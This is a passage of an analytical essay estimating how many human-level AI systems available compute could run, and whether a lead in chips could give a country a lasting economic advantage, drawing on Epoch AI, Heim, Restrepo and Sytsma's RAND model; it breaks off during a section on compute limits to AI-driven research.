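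He then argues that the card can meet the memory requirements. A chip has to fetch the numbers it works on, and a 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes a second. Byrnes concluded from a comparison with language models that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system at the new limit would not fit on the card. Byrnes kept his probabilities because he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also thinks that a person isn't using most of what they know at any moment, so a program might not have to read all of it.

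Critics reply that an efficient brain-like system would still have to account for each synapse, even if the information stored there is highly redundant. The 4090 reaches its peak speed only on dense arithmetic, which processes every entry in a large table of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so most entries in a table of the brain's wiring would be zeros. One critic calculates that running a brain model this way would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program could skip the zeros, but it would then have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory, which would take a hundred 4090s. An engineer who works on inference chips allows one byte per connection, or 68 terabytes in all, and estimates that this would take almost a thousand data-centre chips.

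Byrnes answers that software does not have to store knowledge the way a brain does. By his rough estimate, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, uses about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas do for a comparable thought. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is something like a human thought, which nobody knows how to test.

Byrnes thinks his most likely mistake is assuming that researchers will find all the principles that make the brain efficient. They might miss one and make up for it with more chips, which is a fair description of present methods. DeepSeek-V3 is not a human-level system, yet at one byte per parameter it would fill the memory of 28 RTX 4090s. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also far less optimistic than Byrnes. When he wrote, their median estimate of the compute needed was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after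 the first demonstration of an AI that matches people, even though they used a lower standard than his.

Still, even the critics' figures are small by the standards of the AI industry. If running one human-level system takes a thousand chips, many companies and universities could run one, though few households could.

### Estimates from language models

A language model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. Suppose that a human-level system has 200 billion active parameters, that each copy produces 50 tokens a second, and that the chips run at 20% of their 16-bit peak. The sum for 100,000 H100s is then:

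One copy: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

The cluster: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Copies: 2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 2 × 10¹³ = 1 million

Each H100 supports ten copies on average. The answer changes in direct proportion to each assumption:

| Change to one assumption | Copies on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 million |
| 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 million |
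| 2 trillion active parameters | 100,000 |
| 10 tokens a second per copy | 5 million |
| 5% utilisation | 250,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.5 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2 million |

The size of the model is the least certain of these. If training human-level AI takes a hundred times as much compute as today's training runs, and developers keep increasing model size in step with data, the model will have ten times as many parameters, and each chip would run a tenth as many copies.

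Utilisation is low mainly because fetching data from memory is slow. A typical AI chip of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, so it would sit idle unless it used each parameter it fetched for many copies at once. Sharing parameters this way works well when the copies are answering short questions. In a long task, each copy also builds up its own record of what it has read and done, and the chip has to fetch each record separately. AI workers on long projects would build up such records, so 20% utilisation may be too optimistic.

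For comparison with a real company, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that around September 2025 OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce a token. It combines the daily output implied by these figures with a second estimate, based on the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day, to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the output of 4.4 million copies each producing 50 tokens a second, or about nine copies for each H100-equivalent. The close match with the example suggests that the method works for present models, but it can't show how large a human-level model would be.

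### What a copy is worth

A copy running nonstop at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that measure, one copy does the work of 18 people.

But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In tests by METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks take skilled people, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a copy does the work of between half a person and five people. The million copies in the example would do the work of 500,000 to 18 million full-time workers.

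Epoch combines the two conversions and estimates that OpenAI's chips could support 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate counts only work that GPT-5 could already do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, as Carlsmith's estimate suggests, the same chips would support only about 100,000.

Much of this gap probably exists because the two methods measure different things. Carlsmith's figure is meant to cover everything the brain does, including vision and learning new skills, while the language-model figure is the compute needed to run a system that cannot yet do all of a skilled person's work. If human-level systems are larger than today's models, or need more tokens to get things right, the higher estimate of the number of copies will fall towards the lower one.

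### Published counts of the first AI population

Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024), in *Counting AGIs*, compared earlier estimates of how many human-level systems would exist at first and made several of their own. Most such estimates assume that a developer will run its new system on the chips that trained it. Since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference about two, the number of parameters cancels out:

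copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of the training run in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens over 72 days, that gives about 145,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, if the chips are as busy in inference as in training. A larger model needs more compute to run but also more chips to train, so the number of copies stays the same. Training on more data in the same time requires more chips but doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model, so the cluster supports more copies.

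Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used this reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it, each producing ten words a second. He expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would mean 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token from rising and suggested there might be 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that clusters in about 2027 could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Adjusted for speed, his count may be as high as Aschenbrenner's.

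In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Estimates this large come from assuming that training a system takes vastly more compute than running it. For example, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP uses as much compute as 300 million years of work at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes points out that for people the ratio of training to a year of work is only about 20, since it takes about 20 years to raise an engineer. He has no good explanation for why the two ratios differ by a factor of about ten million. If human-level AI learned as efficiently as people do, the chips used to train it could run very few copies, and it would make more sense to count all the chips others could run it on.

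One of Stewart Hunter and Taylor's own estimates for 2030 starts from Epoch's projection of a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A cluster that finished such a run in 100 days would perform 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough to run 23 million copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Another estimate starts from chips. An H100 can produce about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, so it might produce 2.56 with a model that has a hundred times as many parameters. About 100 million H100-equivalents could then run 26 million copies at ten tokens a second. Their other two methods gave far more extreme results. If the compute needed per token stayed at GPT-4's level, the 2030 cluster could run billions of copies. If it rose in proportion to training compute, an assumption they found hard to justify, the cluster could run only about ten thousand. They also considered models that need up to a thousand times as many tokens as a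 person, which lowers every count. They concluded that the first population of human-level AIs would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods supporting the upper part of that range.

Forecasters also disagree about whose chips to count. A firm whose AI could do skilled work might outbid almost every other customer for rented chips and run its system on much of the world's compute. At ten copies per chip, the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 would support 160 million copies. Stewart Hunter and Taylor prefer to count the training cluster because rival developers would compete for the rest and governments might restrict access to it. Their choice seems reasonable for the first few months, while most other chips are still under existing contracts, but less so after that.

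### When ability depends on more inference

These counts mostly assume that a system gets its ability from training. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute on each task, for example by letting it reason for longer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains how this would reduce the number of copies. If a system reaches human level only by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do 1% as many tasks at once, and the example cluster's million copies become 10,000. Equivalently, the cluster still runs a million copies, each working 100 times more slowly.

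The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace if they need much more inference than today's models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer would earn $50 to $100. If a human-level system needed 100 times as much inference at the same price per token, that hour would cost $100 to $1,000. Ord thinks policymakers could then have time to see such systems, and safety researchers time to study them, before they have much effect on the economy. The developer would also find it harder to buy more chips with the profits from its AI workers.

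High running costs would make a stolen model less valuable. A thief who copies the parameters avoids paying for training but still has to pay for inference, so the theft saves little if inference is the larger expense. This mainly affects thieves who want to use the model on a large scale. One who wants help with a single dangerous project, such as a biological weapon, could afford a hundred times as much inference for it, and more models would then be good enough for the job.

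Open-weight models would become somewhat less important, because everyone who downloads one must supply the compute to run it. An owner of many chips could run more copies than a rival with the same model, and could also get better answers from it, for instance by using a thousand times as much compute on a hard mathematical problem.

Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold can improve results as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of three to ten, but the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

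Distillation could restore many of the lost copies. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers directly. Google DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It repeatedly used a slow search through possible moves to improve on the program's initial move choices, then trained the program to predict the search's results. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a playing-strength rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Distillation therefore produced professional-level play that took little compute to run, but the strongest play still needed the search. Go also has a clear winner, unlike most skilled work, and when Ord wrote, no laboratory had shown comparable gains from repeating this process with language models.

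The available figures suggest that using more inference per task would reduce the number of copies substantially but temporarily. GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person would think in an hour, according to Epoch's conversion of human thought into tokens. If the world's capacity for agentic inference keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch reported, it will make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about three years, though an actor that could not buy new chips would not benefit from that growth. Training runs have also kept growing, so developers do not depend on inference alone for better results. The loss of copies will probably be largest on the hardest problems and much smaller on work that a well-trained model can do quickly.

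### Running one copy and running many

An H100 supports ten copies on average in the example, but one copy cannot run on a tenth of an H100, because the chips have to hold the whole model in memory, including the parameters that are not active for a given token. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need at least nine H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the human-level system in the example had the same ratio of total to active parameters, it would need about 45. Those 45 chips could do enough arithmetic for several hundred copies, although each copy's record of its work would also take up memory.

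On these assumptions, the minimum compute needed to run a human-level system is far less than the compute needed to train one. If a developer published the parameters or somebody stole them, most governments and thousands of companies and universities could obtain the 45 chips needed to run the system.

Clusters would still differ widely in how many copies they could run. A university with 450 H100s could run about 4,500. Huawei's site at Horinger, with about 105,000 H100-equivalents, could run a million, and Colossus 2 could run 15 million. More efficient software would raise all three numbers in the same proportion if everyone had access to it. Even if each copy needed only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that a gaming PC could run one at near human speed, Colossus 2 would run about 3 million.

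Byrnes considers this ratio less important than the number of people who can run such a system at all. He thinks one or a few copies might be able to design and release a deadly pandemic, and that the owners of large clusters may not use their own AI to protect everyone else. People had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming at home, and he doubts that any government could keep track of them without extreme surveillance. For such dangers, what matters is how much compute it takes to run one copy. But a firm or state that wants AI systems as a workforce also has to consider how many copies its rivals can run, and reducing the compute each copy needs doesn't narrow the gap between them. The value of a larger workforce depends on how much the additional copies can still achieve.

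## Whether running more AI workers gives lasting power

If two rivals have equally good human-level systems and one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many copies. The claim that this would give it lasting power rests on four premises:

- Chips limit how much AI labour an actor can use.
- AI labour can replace human labour.
- More labour brings more wealth and military strength.
- Rivals cannot quickly get the chips they lack.

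Together, these points imply that the actor with more chips will produce more as long as its lead in chips lasts. The stronger claim that the lead would grow by itself also requires the extra wealth to pay for still more chips.

### Heim's case for total compute

Lennart Heim, who researches compute policy, applied this argument to the United States and China in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this would matter less than it seemed.

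Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but a rival with ten factories can make far more of it, at a lower cost per unit, and has room to try new products. Similarly, a country with few chips can train one very good model if it prioritizes that project, but it cannot support as many leading AI companies, train as many models at once or serve as many users as a country with more chips. Even American developers spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so much of the benefit of extra chips comes from other uses.

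He suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues one has never met. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Their output would strengthen the American economy and compound the country's advantage over time.

The ratio is uncertain even within Heim's article, whose chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of about six. Heim also doesn't estimate how much ten times as many virtual employees would produce, which matters more to the argument than whether the ratio is six or ten.

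AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues instead that a country's strength in AI depends on how much compute it concentrates in a single project. The group estimated that Google then had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. It thought China could stay three to six months behind the United States with a fifth as much compute, partly by pooling chips in one national effort. This is a good reason not to use national totals to predict who will have the best model. It is a weaker objection to Heim's argument about workers, because copies of a finished model can work separately in data centres that belong to different companies.

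### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, explains how a country's output could come to depend on its compute. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of economically valuable work. This is broader than human-level AI as most writers use the term, because it includes physical work. In his model, people and computers can both do any kind of work, and their contributions add up:

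work done = work by people + (compute assigned ÷ compute needed to match one person)

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and keeping a country secure. He calls other work, perhaps including hospitality and literature, "supplementary" because the economy can grow without more of it.

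Suppose computers did everything except one bottleneck job, which only people did. As compute grew, the rest of the economy would expand while the amount of that work stayed fixed. Its price would rise until using compute for it became worthwhile. Restrepo concludes that compute will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, output then follows a simple equation:

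output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

Here A is the output that one unit of compute produces. The population stays roughly the same size while compute grows, so human labour becomes a negligible part of the total and output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, A rises and output grows faster than compute.

Restrepo models a single economy, but his equation can also be used to compare two. Suppose two countries each have human labour worth 100 units of compute, and one has 100 units of compute while the other has 10. If their methods are equally good, the ratio of their outputs is 200 to 110, so a tenfold lead in compute gives only a 1.8-fold lead in output. If both countries increase their compute a hundredfold, the ratio becomes 10,100 to 1,100, or about 9.2. A compute lead would matter little at first and much more once AI labour exceeded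 human labour.

The chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported about 3 million human-level systems according to the estimate based on the brain, or 160 million according to the one based on language models. The world has more than 3 billion human workers. If compute kept tripling every year, AI workers would outnumber human workers after about six years on the lower estimate and three on the higher.

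### Whether extra chips would find useful work

Chips set an upper limit on AI labour, but an economy may stay well below that limit. Restrepo considers two extreme cases. In one, compute is scarce, and firms automate a task only when they have enough chips to make it worthwhile, so more chips lead directly to more automation. In the other, compute is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. A country with ten times the chips then has little advantage until somebody works out how to automate more tasks.

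In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a mixture of the two because tasks differ so much in the compute they need. They also point out that people may remain cheaper than AI long after AI can do their jobs, citing a study of computer vision that found employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. GPT-5 could already do some software work for much less than an engineer's wage, so the delay will probably vary widely between occupations. Where people remain cheaper, nobody will want to buy the labour that extra chips could provide.

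Thompson and his co-authors also question whether AI can replace people at everything. Much of the value of sport, for example, comes from watching people struggle and succeed. But they acknowledge that this does little to weaken Restrepo's conclusion, since growth only requires AI to do enough jobs for output to keep rising.

### Factories, robots and electricity

If a country multiplies its labour by ten but keeps the same factories and machines, its output will grow less than tenfold. The shortfall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often assume that this elasticity is 1 for labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). In that case, if capital initially earns 30% of income, ten times the labour produces five times the output. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital's initial share is the same, ten times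 the labour produces only 2.7 times the output, and no amount of extra labour can raise output more than 3.3-fold.

These calculations hold capital fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two but not for twenty, because AI workers could design machines and factories and direct robots to build them. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. His model assumes computers can control whatever machinery a job requires, and he sometimes treats "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy. Thompson and colleagues reply that his results hold only if AI can also replace inputs such as materials, space and energy. Rare earth minerals, for instance, could limit growth no matter how many AI workers a country had.

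Electricity limits how many AI workers an actor can run, and less efficient chips need more of it to do the same work. Heim estimated that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, with higher energy use and harder engineering. An actor could therefore have enough chips for its planned workforce but too few power stations to run them.

Factories matter especially for military strength. AI engineers might improve a drone's design within weeks, but factories would still have to build the thousands of drones an army needs. Cyber operations and intelligence analysis depend much less on factories, so a compute lead would probably help there first. Neither Heim nor Restrepo estimates how much military strength a larger AI workforce would bring.

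### Better workers, more workers and better use of them

A larger AI workforce may also lose to a better one. In Restrepo's model, a better system needs less compute to match a person at a given task. If a rival's system needs a tenth as much, a tenfold lead in chips gives no advantage on that task. Restrepo also assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of quality. If that is wrong, some tasks are beyond the weaker system no matter how many copies its owner runs, just as a thousand average mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician could.

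In practice, the actor with more chips is likely to have the better model too. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years of progress in models. An actor with more chips can also use long reasoning more readily. Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that such reasoning ties up chips that could be serving other users.

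Alexander divides the AI competition into compute, models and applications, and thinks China's best chance is in applications. He thinks the United States is far ahead in compute and somewhat ahead in models. But China is already better at most kinds of advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure, and its government can more easily override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property. He says China plans to spend about ten years catching up in chip production, and until then will try to stay within a year or two of American models and use its own as widely as possible. If America's better AI mostly answers questions in a data centre while China's is already running robots, drones and missile targeting systems, China could end up ahead.

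Faster adoption could offset much of a compute lead. If the United States had ten times as many chips as China but used only 20% of them for productive work, while China used 80%, the United States would have 2.5 times as much AI labour at work. China's factories could reduce that advantage further, because each AI worker there would have more machines to direct.

Alexander replies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make a lead in robots and drones much less impressive. A country that reached it a year or two before its rivals might not need to have adopted earlier systems well. Human-level AI could also weaken China's advantage by making adoption easier. Companies are slow to adopt AI partly because they need skilled people to reorganise their work around it, and human-level systems could do some of that reorganising. They would help less where the obstacle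 was a law, a union agreement or a missing factory.

### How quickly rivals could get chips

The premise that rivals cannot quickly get chips has exceptions. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had broken American export rules by making about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei through another Chinese company. Heim estimates these had as much computing power as about a million H100s, more than a third of the compute ChinaTalk thought China had in April 2026. He believed smuggling was tiny by comparison, with estimates in the tens of thousands of chips. Epoch later gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests he underestimated it.

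Money is another constraint on Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would therefore probably remain behind for some time even if the United States lifted its export controls. The leader keeps its advantage as long as its stock of chips grows at least as fast as its rivals' stocks.

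### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an actor to dominate the world. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, proposes an economic counterpart. A country has this advantage if its lead keeps widening by itself and its rival cannot restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The advantage gives the country the resources to dominate others, whether or not it tries to.

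Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, which have the same production function. Output depends on capital, the quality of technology, and labour, which is simply human labour plus AI labour. He then tracks three gaps between the blocs:

- the technology gap, Δx, which is how much better the leader's technology is;
- the deployment gap, Δz, which is how much more AI labour the leader wants to use in its economy;
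- the hardware gap, Δh, which is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

He measures each gap as a logarithm, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal and a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

At the start, the leader enjoys a head start that raises all three gaps. When that ends, each gap would usually shrink, because the follower copies technology and builds its own data centres. But the gaps also feed one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve their AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. These are the main quantities in the model and the ranges Sytsma gives them:

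| Symbol | Meaning | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which a technology lead shrinks (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which a deployment lead shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which a hardware lead shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a lead in actual use adds to the technology lead | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology lead adds to the deployment lead | 0 to 1 |
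| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.10 |

The outcome depends on whether hardware is slack or binding. Hardware is slack if the leader has enough to use AI as widely as it wants. Technology and deployment can then reinforce each other without investment in hardware, and the gaps widen if βρ > λxλz. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

Hardware is binding if the leader's desired lead in deployment is larger than its lead in hardware. It can then use only as much AI as its hardware allows, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. If investment also responds quickly to profits, the income gap equals Δx + Δh, and the two gaps change each year as follows:

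change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔh

change in Δh = μ(Δx + Δh) + λhΔh

Hardware appears twice in the second equation because a hardware lead raises income, which pays for more hardware. Without other influences, a hardware lead therefore changes at the rate λh + μ.

When λx and λh + μ are both negative, each gap would shrink if the other did not support it. The gaps widen if the support they give each other is stronger than the forces shrinking them:

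βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side is the effect of hardware on technology times the effect of technology on hardware, and the right side is the product of the rates at which the two gaps would each shrink on their own. Sytsma derives this condition in an appendix and adds two others that must also hold for the gaps to close. The sum λx + λh + μ must be negative, and the parameter for how strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment must be greater than λz. The last condition always holds within his ranges, because he sets that parameter to be positive and λz to be negative.

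For example, let λx = −0.15, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.5, and compare two values of μ:

| | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| βμ | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| λx(λh + μ) | 0.0225 | 0.0255 |
| λx + λh + μ | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Result | Gaps widen | Gaps close |
| Eventual yearly change in the gaps | +0.8% | −3.7% |
| A 30% income lead after 20 years at that rate | 36% | 13% |

The tipping point in this example is at μ ≈ 0.046. The two cases lie on either side of it, but their results over 20 years differ less than "diverge" and "converge" suggest. In the diverging case, the logarithmic gap takes about 85 years to double, so a lead in this model can be permanent and still grow very slowly.

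Sytsma sets the range of μ to roughly match the share of output that a country invests in AI infrastructure each year. His lower bound of 0.3% reflects spending on cloud computing in late 2025, and his upper bound of 10% represents a wartime effort. The tipping point in the example would be about 4.6%. If all of the AI industry's current spending of close to $1 trillion a year counted as American, it would be about 3% of American output, which is closer to the tipping point than to Sytsma's lower bound. But the other values in the example are only illustrative, and a smaller β or faster imitation would raise the tipping point.

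Slow investment does not change the tipping point. Sytsma also considers a case in which capital takes years to adjust to higher productivity, and his conditions for that case include the same inequality. The income gap takes longer to appear, which gives the follower more time to respond, but the lead eventually widens if the feedback is strong enough.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from his ranges and simulated 20 years of results. He tested four head-start lengths, each with fast and slow investment. The published counts imply 500 runs for each combination, or 4,000 in total. He counted the runs that were converging and those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

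| Head start | Fast investment: converging | Fast investment: 100-fold gap | Slow investment: converging | Slow investment: 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gaps were widening but had not reached 100-fold. After 20 years, the average leader in these runs had an income only 30% higher than its rival's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, because convergence depends on the feedback between the gaps rather than their initial size.

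Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that a lead in AI directly speeds up further AI progress (often called an intelligence explosion). Another 80 reached that gap through the loop in which income pays for hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. About 85% of random draws with a negative λx would satisfy the flywheel's inequality. But as the leader uses more AI, it usually runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main source of growth in its lead.

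These results reflect Sytsma's choice of ranges more than the likelihood of a decisive advantage. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of runs, or 2,500, and a positive value always makes the gaps widen in this model. That accounts for most of the roughly 79% of runs that diverged. Among the other 1,500 or so runs, which had no intelligence explosion, more than half converged and only 82, or about one in 18, reached a 100-fold gap. These are the relevant runs for the claim that a larger AI workforce gives lasting power by itself. They suggest that it can, but that the usual result is convergence or a modest lead.

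Extreme gaps also took longer to develop in those 82 runs. With an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and the other cases generally took longer.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries through standards, procurement rules and similar measures. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years:

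| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Policies that failed sometimes still delayed the 100-fold gap. Medium denial postponed it by an average of 4.9 years without an intelligence explosion and 0.9 years with one. Acting earlier also helped. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower applied it early.

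The earlier example, with μ = 0.05, helps explain why denial works better than containment. Medium denial reduces β to 0.4 and μ to 0.04 and makes both leads fade faster. The left side of the inequality falls to 0.016 and the right side rises to 0.034, so the gaps close. Medium containment reduces β to 0.45, which brings both sides to 0.0225, the tipping point. Its other effects are on deployment, which matters little when hardware is the limit.

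The percentages for scenarios without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs, so they are imprecise. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial against a leader five times richer. The United States and its allies now hold most of the chips and most of the supply chain, so a follower could deny the leader hardware only if it controlled something else the leader needed, such as a mineral or an essential component.

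### How far to trust the model

The most important assumption in Sytsma's model is perfect substitution, meaning that AI can do any job a person can and that its labour adds directly to human labour. In another appendix, he considers the case where AI and people are only partial substitutes. A decisive advantage remains possible, but extra AI labour has less effect while human labour is still important. For example, if AI and people contribute equally, a small percentage lead in AI labour raises total labour by only half that percentage. Any feedback that depends on AI labour weakens in proportion. This dampening fades as AI takes over more of the work, so partial substitution would slow divergence most in the early years, when the follower has the best chance of catching up.

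Several of the ranges have little or no evidence behind them. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and that he let them vary from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. Other ranges have some basis. For hardware, he used the time it takes to build chip plants (2.5 to 6.5 years) and data centres (1.25 to 5.5 years). For the upper limit of λx, he started from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research. He then assumed that half of that progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead over the follower. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the share of runs with an intelligence explosion would fall from 62% to about 40%.

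The head starts are also large. At the midpoint of Sytsma's ranges, a two-year head start adds about 1 to the logarithm of each of the technology and deployment gaps. With fast investment and enough hardware, this makes the leader about seven times richer, before either gap fades or the gaps feed back on each other. The highest values in the ranges would make it more than 50 times richer. A 100-fold gap in those runs is therefore less remarkable than it sounds.

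The model also assumes that the forces pulling the blocs together stay equally strong as the gap grows. A follower that is far behind might copy more, save more or form alliances, none of which the model includes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large size. He also leaves out trade, which could let a follower benefit from the leader's AI, and assumes that AI systems do what their owners intend.

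The model has only one kind of product, so it can't represent a follower that is much poorer overall but better at making drones or missiles. It also covers only income. At the 100-fold gap, a leader that spent 10% of its output on hardware would spend as much in a year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten. That would make it almost impossible for the follower to catch up economically. But Sytsma does not claim that the leader could then coerce the follower, which would depend on institutions, strategy and deterrence. A poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one, unless the richer country's AI workers find a way to defend against those weapons.

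## Whether compute limits AI systems that do AI research

In Sytsma's simulations, almost all the 100-fold income gaps came from runs in which a lead in AI directly sped up further AI progress. The number of chips required for such a lead would depend on how AI research works.

Researchers, human or artificial, think of ways to improve a model and then test them, usually by training a smaller model. If most ideas are worthless until tested, a million AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips, and the developer with the most chips would improve its AI fastest. A developer with fewer chips but better AI researchers might overtake it if careful thought can replace most of the tests.

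A "software intelligence explosion" would be AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. This feedback loop could fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce, or if the workforce runs short of compute for its experiments.

### A formula for researchers and experiments

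Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), where ρ (rho) is a parameter. At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits how high Y can go.

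Suppose that K and L both start at 1, which makes Y equal to 1, and that ρ = −0.4 and a = 0.5. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays the same, L^−0.4 shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains:

Y → 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^−2.5 ≈ 5.7

An unlimited number of researchers would therefore make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. The table shows the pace for other values of ρ, still with a = 0.5 and fixed compute:

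| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
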